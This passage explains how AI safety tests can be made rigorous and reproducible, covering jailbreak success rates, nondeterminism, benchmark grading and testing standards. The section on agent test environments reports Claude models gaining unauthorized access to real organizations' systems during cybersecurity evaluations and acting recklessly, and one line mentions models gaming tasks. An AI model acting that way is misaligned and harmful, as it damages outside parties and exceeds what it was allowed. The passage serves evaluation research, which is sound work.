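Beyer and colleagues measured how much small implementation differences can change a safety result. They ran one well-known automated attack against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in six setups, each of which a competent researcher might have chosen. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if it worked at any step of its search.

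| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's message template, strict limits on the attack text, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Same, with a template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Same as the first, with a common attack program's own limits | 78% |
| Same as the first, with a wider range of characters allowed | 73% |
| Same as the first, with weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
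| Same as the first, with no system message | 47% |

The comparison has no margins of error, so the difference between 77% and 78% probably means nothing. The drop to 47% is much too large to dismiss for that reason. It may also be more than an implementation detail, because a model without its system message is a different system from the one people normally use. If a paper reports only "Llama 3.1 8B", readers can't tell which of these systems it tested.

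Some faults are invisible in the output. In another experiment, the attack program mishandled a space character, and its success rate fell by 28%, which would have made the model look safer. Most programs strip such characters before displaying the text, so a researcher reading the responses would have seen nothing wrong.

Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by attack and model, reaching 25% for some attacks. They recommend reporting results from several judges and having a person check about 100 examples whenever the attack or defence is new.

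Standard software would remove many of these differences, but researchers often write their own because the shared tools can be inflexible or unreliable. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that researchers get little academic credit for maintaining such tools.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding.

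Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the last ones. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

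The order of additions changes because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and its software picks a fast order for each batch size. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In ordinary language model use, the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

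*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes how a lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens.

Software can force the additions into a fixed order, but this makes the model run more slowly. The lab's version slowed a model by 61.5%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS, which develops a program for running open models, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Its program also accepts a random seed for each request, so a tester can repeat a run exactly even at higher temperatures. This works only if the tester runs the model or the provider offers the option.

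Exact repetition helps find bugs, but it doesn't make a failure rate more accurate. A run that always gives the same 2,000 responses is still one sample of what the assistant might say. In Larsen's experiments, the verdict changed between seeds for 12–24% of prompts at temperature 1, and for fewer at temperature 0. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone, so the team should save the judge's outputs as well as the assistant's.

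### When the model changes behind its name

A provider may replace a model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such updates among the reasons the same request can get a different answer later. OpenAI warns of changes over time and provides a system fingerprint field to help users track them. If the fingerprint changes between two runs, the team knows that something has changed, but not whether the change affects safety.

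Where no such field exists, the phishing team can keep a small set of reference prompts and send them at the start and end of every test. Prompts that fail about half the time are best. If 20 such prompts get 10 responses each, a change in their failure rate from 50% to 70% would be clearly visible. Prompts that never fail would probably reveal only a drastic change for the worse. A stable result doesn't prove that the model is the same, because an update may affect only other kinds of request.

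If the reference results change, the team shouldn't pool responses from before and after the change. Once a provider withdraws a version, no outsider can repeat the test on it, so the saved transcripts become the only evidence anyone can recheck. For an open model, the team can keep a copy of the weights.

### From objective to transcript review

Two official documents describe how to run an automated test from start to finish. NIST released the first, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), as an initial public draft in January 2026, and it was apparently still a draft in early December. It divides the practices into three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The second, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds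 on the NIST draft and adds detail for outside evaluators. Both documents focus mainly on capability, but a safety team can follow most of the same steps.

The evaluator writes down why the test is taking place and what it should measure. The Network considers preregistration good practice, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before getting access to the model. The phishing team could state beforehand that it will advise the bank against a licence if the upper bound on the failure rate exceeds 5%, so that it can't move the threshold after seeing the result.

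The protocol covers the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. The Network wants the scoring to be the same for every model, but allows different prompts if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. For agents, the evaluator also has to limit how much computing they can use. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary of the NIST draft, gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of such a limit.

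The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The researchers ran 14 models five times on each task and found that models with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns, as the three invented phishing assistants do.

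Each version of the test needs its own number. The Network suggests the scheme that programmers use, in which 1.0.0 becomes 2.0.0 after a major design change, 1.1.0 after an addition and 1.0.1 after a bug fix. A new rubric for the phishing judge should probably count as a major change, because scores from before and after it can't be compared. The parts of the code should also be separate, so that the team can replace the judge without changing the prompts.

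In Inspect, an open-source program from AISI, a test combines a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a scorer. The program sends the requests, handles errors and logs the results. Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, both give access to many public benchmarks. A second team can run the same Inspect file on another model with little extra work, but the software can't check whether the prompts are any good.

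The Network advises running a small part of the test first, to check that the logs are complete and the results look plausible, then alternating between small and larger runs until everything works. Each log should be labelled as debugging, tuning or final test. Without these labels, somebody may later mix trial responses into the result or pick the most flattering of several runs.

**Debugging.** A perfect score can be a sign of a fault. If the phishing assistant never fails on French prompts, the server may have returned empty responses, which the judge counted as refusals. The answer key can also be wrong. In a customer service benchmark, the Princeton researchers found that grading errors made agents that had solved a task correctly look overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

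Finally, people read transcripts, especially of failed runs and strange outputs, and sort the problems into categories. A language model can scan the transcripts nobody has time to read, but the evaluator has to validate that model as they would a judge. If the reviewers find a fault, they record it and decide which parts of the test to run again.

All this takes staff time and computing power. The Network does not say which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first. For a small team, saving complete transcripts is probably the best place to start, because it takes little of either and lets the team correct many other mistakes later.

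### Publishing the prompts or keeping them secret

A second team needs the 200 prompts to repeat the phishing test exactly. But if the company publishes them, they may end up in the training data of later models. This contamination raises scores on a knowledge test because the model has seen the answers. It can also raise scores on a safety test, because a model may learn to refuse those 200 prompts while still helping with similar ones. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model trained to resist attacks on one dataset will look more robust on that dataset than it really is.

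Keeping a test secret also has a drawback, because the public has to trust the tester's judgement on every item. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that many of the "harmful" prompts in a jailbreak study were harmless, but they had to be able to read the prompts to do so.

One partial remedy is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a public benchmark place in its files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data. Testers can check whether a model can reproduce the string, which would suggest that it was trained on the files. The NIST draft recommends canary strings, according to DCOD. The strings don't help if someone copies the prompts to another website without them.

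The phishing team could instead write 400 prompts, divide them at random, and publish only half. Suppose a later version of the assistant answers each prompt once, and fails on none of the public prompts but 8 of the private ones. If both halves were equally hard for it, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The team would have good evidence of contamination, and outsiders could still inspect the 200 public prompts.

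Private prompts don't stay private forever, because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to its developer's servers. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new test sets regularly, for example every quarter. The evaluator can also ask the developer not to keep the prompts, and researchers are working on technical safeguards. In March 2026, CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

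NIST now also runs the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses unpublished test data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts contribute datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. NIST scores all the models the same way and promises that none will be trained on the data. Developers can compare their results with those of other models, and the experts learn how leading models perform on their tasks.

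The programme began in July 2026 with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It therefore doesn't yet test whether a chat assistant refuses harmful requests. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results. Still, the same arrangement could work for safety prompts, with an independent body holding them and checking their quality.

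### The environment of an agent test

An agent needs somewhere to act during a test, such as a simulated company network or a mailbox, and this environment can affect the result as much as the prompts do. If the phishing assistant can search the live web, a team that repeats the test next month will get different search results. Using a saved copy of the relevant pages avoids this but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

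Mistakes in the environment can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. However, a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. In one exercise, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website.

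These runs no longer measured the ability to find hidden information on an isolated network, which the protocol described. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed at the time. The earliest of the six runs took place in April. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had to repeat the review because its automated search had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing material for an outside investigation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The repeat review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

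Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could also test its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything was simulated. Researchers then restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points within its saved transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

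Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models always said before acting that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. A safe copy of the test can't reproduce the most important fact about the original incidents, which is that the environment was real.

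Correct configuration doesn't remove the danger either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with AISI's test of Mythos 5, in which the model took unauthorized actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance advising evaluators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before each evaluation, connections only to approved addresses, and a way to stop the agent quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

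If the phishing team tests its assistant as an agent, it should save an exact copy of the environment and list every system the agent may contact. Before each run, a script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address. If the attempt succeeds when it should fail, the run doesn't start.

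## Judging published tests and standards

The bank that wants to license the phishing assistant may not have to pay for a second test. Developers and researchers publish many safety results, and the bank could rely on one that is good enough. To find out whether a result is good enough, someone has to grade its published description against the six requirements.

### Grading a test

The appraiser first writes down the claim the result needs to support, because a test that is adequate for one claim can be useless for another. A one-shot failure rate on English prompts may be enough to compare two versions of the assistant, but it is little help if the bank is mainly worried about a persistent fraudster who writes in French.

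| Requirement | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | A reader can name the system, prompts, number of attempts and failure criterion behind the figure | One of these is missing or vague | The figure is just called "safety" |
| Traceable inputs | Each prompt leads back to a written rule, directly or through its category | Only some prompts do | The makers used whatever prompts were at hand |
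| Validated judge | True and false positive rates, from human labels on the tested models' responses | Overall agreement only, or labels from other models | No human check |
| Stated uncertainty | An interval that fits the claim | An interval or discussion that covers only some of the variation | Single figures |
| Carry-over to real use | A comparison with real use, or prompts sampled from it | A clear account of how the test differs from real use | Neither |
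| Executable protocol | Another team has everything it needs | Some settings or prompts are missing | Only a summary exists |

Published descriptions often omit details. If a paper doesn't mention a human check on its judge, the team may still have done one, so the appraiser should write "not reported" and ask. Until the team answers, the bank should give the result no more weight than if nobody had checked.

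Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because one bad failure can make the other five grades irrelevant. The phishing judge's 5% false positive rate turned a true failure rate of 2% into a measured rate of 6.7%, and better documentation would not have fixed that. It also helps if two people grade the test separately, since it is often debatable whether a criterion is "partly met" or "not met".

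### AIR 2024

Yu and colleagues graded AIR 2024 with their own 37-item checklist. They found that it fully addressed 7 items, partly addressed 15 and did not address the other 15.

This sounds worse than it is. A lenient reader who accepted every "partly" would count 22 items instead of 7. Some of the items also have little to do with whether a score is sound. For example, a way for outsiders to submit new risks would help keep the benchmark up to date, but the bank doesn't need it to interpret this year's result. Going through the six requirements is more useful.

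AIR 2024 meets the requirement for a defined quantity if the claim is about refusals, but not if the claim is about harm, because the responses that aren't refusals include ambiguous ones.

The prompts are the benchmark's strongest point, since their categories come from named regulations and company policies. Its makers also mapped three earlier benchmarks onto these categories, and the most comprehensive covered only 71% of them. This comparison somewhat favors the new benchmark, because any benchmark will look complete when measured against its own list. Yu and colleagues note that the makers write little about risks that no regulation or policy mentions yet.

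The judge only partly meets the requirement, because its kappa of 0.86 doesn't reveal the two error rates separately.

AIR 2024 does not meet the requirement for stated uncertainty, but readers can estimate some of it themselves. In the leaderboard results that Yu and colleagues reproduce, the self-harm refusal rates of all 20 models are multiples of 1/90 after rounding, so that category probably has 90 prompts with one response each. Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 100% then means no failures in 90 trials, but by the rule of three, its true rate of non-refusal could still be as high as 3.3%. Claude 3 Opus scored 97.8%, with a Wilson interval from about 92% to 99%. The two models differ by two prompts, which is too few to rank them. These calculations treat the prompts as independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Over the whole benchmark, however, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 85% of requests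 and DBRX Instruct 25%, a difference large enough to be clear without an interval.

AIR 2024 uses mostly machine-written prompts and single-message conversations, so it provides hardly any evidence that its refusal rates carry over to real use. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 68% use only single-message conversations. "Not met" seems the right grade, though a more generous appraiser could give some credit for the links to regulation.

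The protocol is partly executable, because another team would have to guess some of the judge's settings and whether the makers used the judge through the API or the chat interface. The bank could use AIR 2024 to rule out a model that seldom refuses, but not to choose between two good models.

### AILuminate

MLCommons and the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation built AILuminate as a safety benchmark for the whole industry. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots in English. MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1. The 12 hazard categories include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law.

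AILuminate meets the requirement for traceable inputs because its written standard defines each hazard, describes the kinds of user that the prompts represent, and explains what makes a response a violation. MLCommons releases one set of prompts for practice but keeps another hidden from outsiders, so the protocol is only partly executable.

Several language models fine-tuned for the task judge the responses together, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check the models' judgments. How much the bank can trust these judgments depends on their error rates for the particular model it wants to license. MLCommons listed judge error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" among the limitations of version 0.5 of its separate jailbreak benchmark.

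AILuminate converts the results into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing them with a reference system. Nonexperts can easily understand a grade, but it doesn't show the failure rate. Suppose the reference system fails on 4% of prompts and the bank's candidate on 2%. The candidate looks good by comparison but still gives one bad response in 50. If MLCommons later picked a safer reference system, the unchanged candidate could drop a grade. Two models with almost equal failure rates can also get different grades if they fall on either side of a boundary. Ghosh and colleagues discuss the variance of scores and grades and acknowledge uncertainty about the judge, so "partly met" is fair for both the defined quantity and the uncertainty.

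The bank should also check more than the overall grade, because a model could do well overall and badly on the one category that matters to the bank. AILuminate reports each hazard separately, and phishing would presumably fall under nonviolent crimes.

Ghosh and colleagues state that the benchmark covers only single exchanges and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. MLCommons leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation, such as bias. These limits matter when models are attacked. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned ratings of Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks.

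An appraiser should also consider who made the test. Ghosh and colleagues include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which develop models. The working group was open to anyone and decided by consensus, which reduces the risk of one company shaping the test to suit its products, but the test could still suit developers in general.

### Goals and procedures

A bank could also require that any test follow a published standard, but these documents differ greatly in how much they specify. A simple way to sort them is to imagine two competent teams following the same document independently. If it only says to use a large enough sample, one team might use 50 prompts and the other 5,000, because the document sets a goal without explaining how to meet it. If it says to keep 20–30% of the items for the final result, as the International Network's guidance does, both teams will do much the same thing.

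In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) mostly name goals for evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI). They want evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which they define much as the later EU Code does. They add portability, meaning that different organizations can run the same test on their own equipment without much extra engineering.

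Under each heading, Paskov and colleagues list example practices, such as specifying the sample size and statistical power, randomizing the order of questions, and recording how the test environment differs from the real world. The evaluator still has to decide how large the sample should be and which differences matter. One of their examples shows why it is hard to decide which differences matter. Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but anyone can download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards by further training, so they conclude that the result is a poor guide to the risk in real use. A more detailed description of the test environment would not have solved this problem.

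RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has the same aims except portability. It arranges its suggestions by the stages of an evaluation (design, implementation, execution and documentation), so a team can work through them in order. It covers benchmarks and human uplift studies, and adds suggestions that apply to many kinds of test. RAND calls the collection preliminary, and following it is voluntary.

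The checklist from Yu and colleagues is more specific in places. Evaluators who follow it record the date of access, the temperature and the full system prompt, which two teams would do in the same way. It also includes a worked method for combining failure rates with how common each kind of request is. Other items leave difficult decisions to the evaluator. For instance, evaluators should apply a safety margin when they extrapolate to real use, but the checklist doesn't specify how large it should be. The checklist that accompanies Bean and colleagues' review concentrates on construct validity, so it is most useful for the first two requirements.

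The parts of ISO/IEC 42119, an international series on testing AI, are developed separately, so a claim to follow "ISO/IEC 42119" is too vague. The evaluator should name the part and edition, and state whether it was a finished standard or a draft.

Hardly any of this is compulsory. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to its definition of rigour, while the NIST draft, the Network's guidance, RAND's suggestions and the checklists are all advice.

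The table below gives grades for the two tests. For the two guidance documents, "aim" means they name only a goal, "item" means they name a definite thing to do or report but leave the details open, and "procedure" means two teams following it would do roughly the same thing.

| Requirement | AIR 2024 | AILuminate | Yu and colleagues' checklist | Paskov and colleagues' practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
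| Defined quantity | Met for refusals, not for harm | Partly met: the grade hides the rate | Item | Aim |
| Traceable inputs | Met | Met | Item | Aim |
| Validated judge | Partly met: agreement only | Partly met: people check a small share | Item | Absent |
| Stated uncertainty | Not met | Partly met | Item | Item |
| Carry-over to real use | Not met | Partly met: clear about its limits | Procedure, for prevalence | Item |
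| Executable protocol | Partly met: some judge settings missing | Partly met: hidden prompts | Procedure, for run details | Item |

The empty cell in the last column is a serious gap, because a team could follow every practice that Paskov and colleagues list without ever comparing its judge's verdicts with a person's. The LEST researchers avoided this mistake by reading every flagged response.

### A framework that outsiders can't appraise

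In August 2026, the US government finished a framework for testing how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it in June, and participation is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House announced that the framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

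An appraiser can assess only the framework's topic, because outsiders don't know what counts as a successful attack, how many attempts the model gets, who or what judges the result, or what happens after a bad result. An appraiser would therefore mark all six requirements "not reported". The framework may be excellent, but the public would learn almost nothing from a developer's announcement that its model had done well.

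CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and there was no sign of its publication by early December. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to release it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer therefore can't prepare for the tests or check its own model against them.

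The best argument for keeping the tests secret is that they concern offensive hacking. A commentator in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that their real use is to let the government learn early what is coming, which it might reasonably want to keep secret. The commentator concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines.

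This is a good reason to hide the attack scenarios, but a much weaker one for hiding the number of attempts, the scoring rule or how the testers calculate uncertainty, since none of these would help anyone break into a computer. AILuminate shows that a tester can hide prompts and still publish most of the method.

The government has also become less open about its other tests. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

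### What outside evaluators say

People who test models professionally are fairly pessimistic about their field. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

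Older scoring methods also fall short for agents. If the task is to book a flight, they check only whether the agent booked the right one. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that such a check can miss a huge mistake the agent makes along the way, and that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

None of them thinks testing is pointless. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal, and calls this really good news. Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Stosz also thinks transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

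Many of their complaints are about working conditions rather than science. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, under which they answer questions about their access and conflicts of interest. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time, but it was still useful because it made the shortage public, which an appraiser couldn't have learned from the final result alone.

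Evaluators would benefit from longer contracts and from laws that require their services, and some depend on the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Any appraisal should consider disclosures like these alongside the six requirements.

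### Whether to standardize now

Thermometers can share a common standard because their scales are based on fixed points, such as the freezing point of water. Yu and colleagues argue that safety scores have no such fixed points. Only 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Developers can therefore choose the test, the number of attempts and the judge that make their model look best, and a buyer who compares two system cards may be comparing different quantities.

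Standards would also make it easier to hold companies to account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He said this would change only if a law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they must be. Such a law would need some description of an adequate test.

Opponents of early standards worry that the methods are too immature to standardize. Paskov and colleagues, who support standards, warn that rigid ones could hold back better methods and do more harm than good. Test items leak into training data, models gain new abilities, and the risks change. If a regulator had made the methods of 2024 compulsory, developers might still have been refining single-message refusal tests in the summer of 2026, when their agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

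Companies could also comply with standards only for show, and Yu and colleagues fear that even their own proposals could be used for such "compliance theater". They see a precedent in research on algorithmic fairness, where convenient metrics satisfied scholars, businesses, advocates and the media but narrowed the debate to technical terms and left out basic questions of justice.

The recent agreement between the White House and six AI companies illustrates the risk. The one-page document commits the companies to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors are due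 a month before the standards they would presumably check. The audits may be thorough, but nothing in these commitments would let an outsider tell whether they are.

Specifying what to standardize resolves much of the disagreement. The rules for reporting a test are ready to be standardized. Statisticians have known for decades how to calculate an interval for a proportion or correct for an imperfect judge, and saving transcripts requires no new science. A rule that every published failure rate must come with its definition, the judge's two error rates, an interval and the run details would not require anyone to use a particular set of prompts. It would also have exposed most of the weaknesses in AIR 2024.

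Fixed prompts and pass marks are harder to justify. If a regulator declared an assistant safe when it failed on fewer than 5% of 200 published phishing prompts, companies would train on those prompts. The threshold would also be arbitrary, because nobody yet knows how much fraud a 5% failure rate leads to. Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent group of independent researchers, within the bodies that the EU's AI Act created, to keep revising the standards. This could work if the group can replace a bad test within months. If each revision takes years, the critics' worry about outdated methods will probably prove right, at least for the prompts and thresholds.

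Reporting rules can become a formality too, because a company can report a correct confidence interval for a meaningless number. But a reader who has the definition of the measure and the test transcripts can at least see the problem.
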